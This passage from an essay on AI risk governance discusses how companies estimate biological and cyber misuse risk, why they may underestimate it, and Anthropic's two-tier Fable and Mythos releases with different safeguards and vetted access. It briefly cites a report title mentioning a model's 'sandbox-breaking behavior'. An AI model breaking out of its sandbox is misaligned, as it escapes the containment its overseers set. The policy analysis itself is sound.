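A biological capability may be dangerous even when the evidence is thin. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would give serious help with weapons. A common procedure for all harms needs a similar default when it cannot produce a reliable estimate of risk. Otherwise companies could avoid restrictions by failing to collect evidence.

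### Who makes the estimates

Koessler and colleagues warn that if risk estimates decide which models a company can release, the company has a reason to underestimate the risk. They suggest involving outsiders and giving separate assessors different parts of the calculation. For example, one could estimate the chance of obtaining materials and another the chance of using them successfully, so that neither could easily adjust an answer to get the result the company wanted.

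They also think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not settle them, because estimates are so unreliable. Crossing a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to test the model further. This makes sense when later evidence can correct a mistake. With contagious germs, the evidence of a mistake may be an epidemic, so someone outside the company should make the final decision.

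Using one procedure for all harms would simplify some of regulators' work. They could use one set of reporting rules, compare different risks, and cover a new harm without designing another system. But they would have to check complicated estimates for every important model, which takes far more expertise than checking the result of one test. A small agency might manage better with a few rough thresholds, even if some were too strict.

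### One model at two access levels

Anthropic's recent releases combine features of several policies. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for both cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do useful work in either field can apply to use Mythos through one of two verification programmes.

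Anthropic's treatment of the two domains became more alike over the year. When it first offered a model in these two forms in June, it gave the less restricted one to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September the vetted partners also included people in the life sciences.

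Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk cyber tasks, such as writing code to exploit a flaw, and most biology research tasks, and an older model answers them instead. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as strong, which would mean that both sets of restrictions have become more precise. The percentages alone are not enough to confirm this, because safeguards that missed dangerous requests more often would also block fewer requests.

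Anthropic still assesses biological and cyber risks differently. For the September version, it compared the model's biological abilities with the written CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. For cybersecurity, it used a range of tests and widened the safety margin because the model had become more capable. It let all users search source code for flaws but kept the biological safeguards from the June model. The November system card also seems to keep the two assessments apart. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts biological threats under the Responsible Scaling Policy and gives cybersecurity its own section.

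Cyber defenders can also use some of the stronger model's abilities without having unrestricted access to it. Pogorelec reports that business customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and tracks whether the customer fixes them. A similar product for biology might let a laboratory check a vaccine design without letting it ask for help with the virus itself, but it would be harder to build because the two tasks often need the same knowledge.

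Anthropic has therefore moved towards one system of access, with a written threshold for biology and a more flexible assessment for cyber. This is some evidence that a company can run a common system without treating the two risks identically, but weaker evidence that the system is safe, because Anthropic chooses the thresholds, vets the users and reports most of the results itself. Anthropic may also have chosen two access levels partly because they are easier to sell and maintain than a separate version of the model for each kind of risk.
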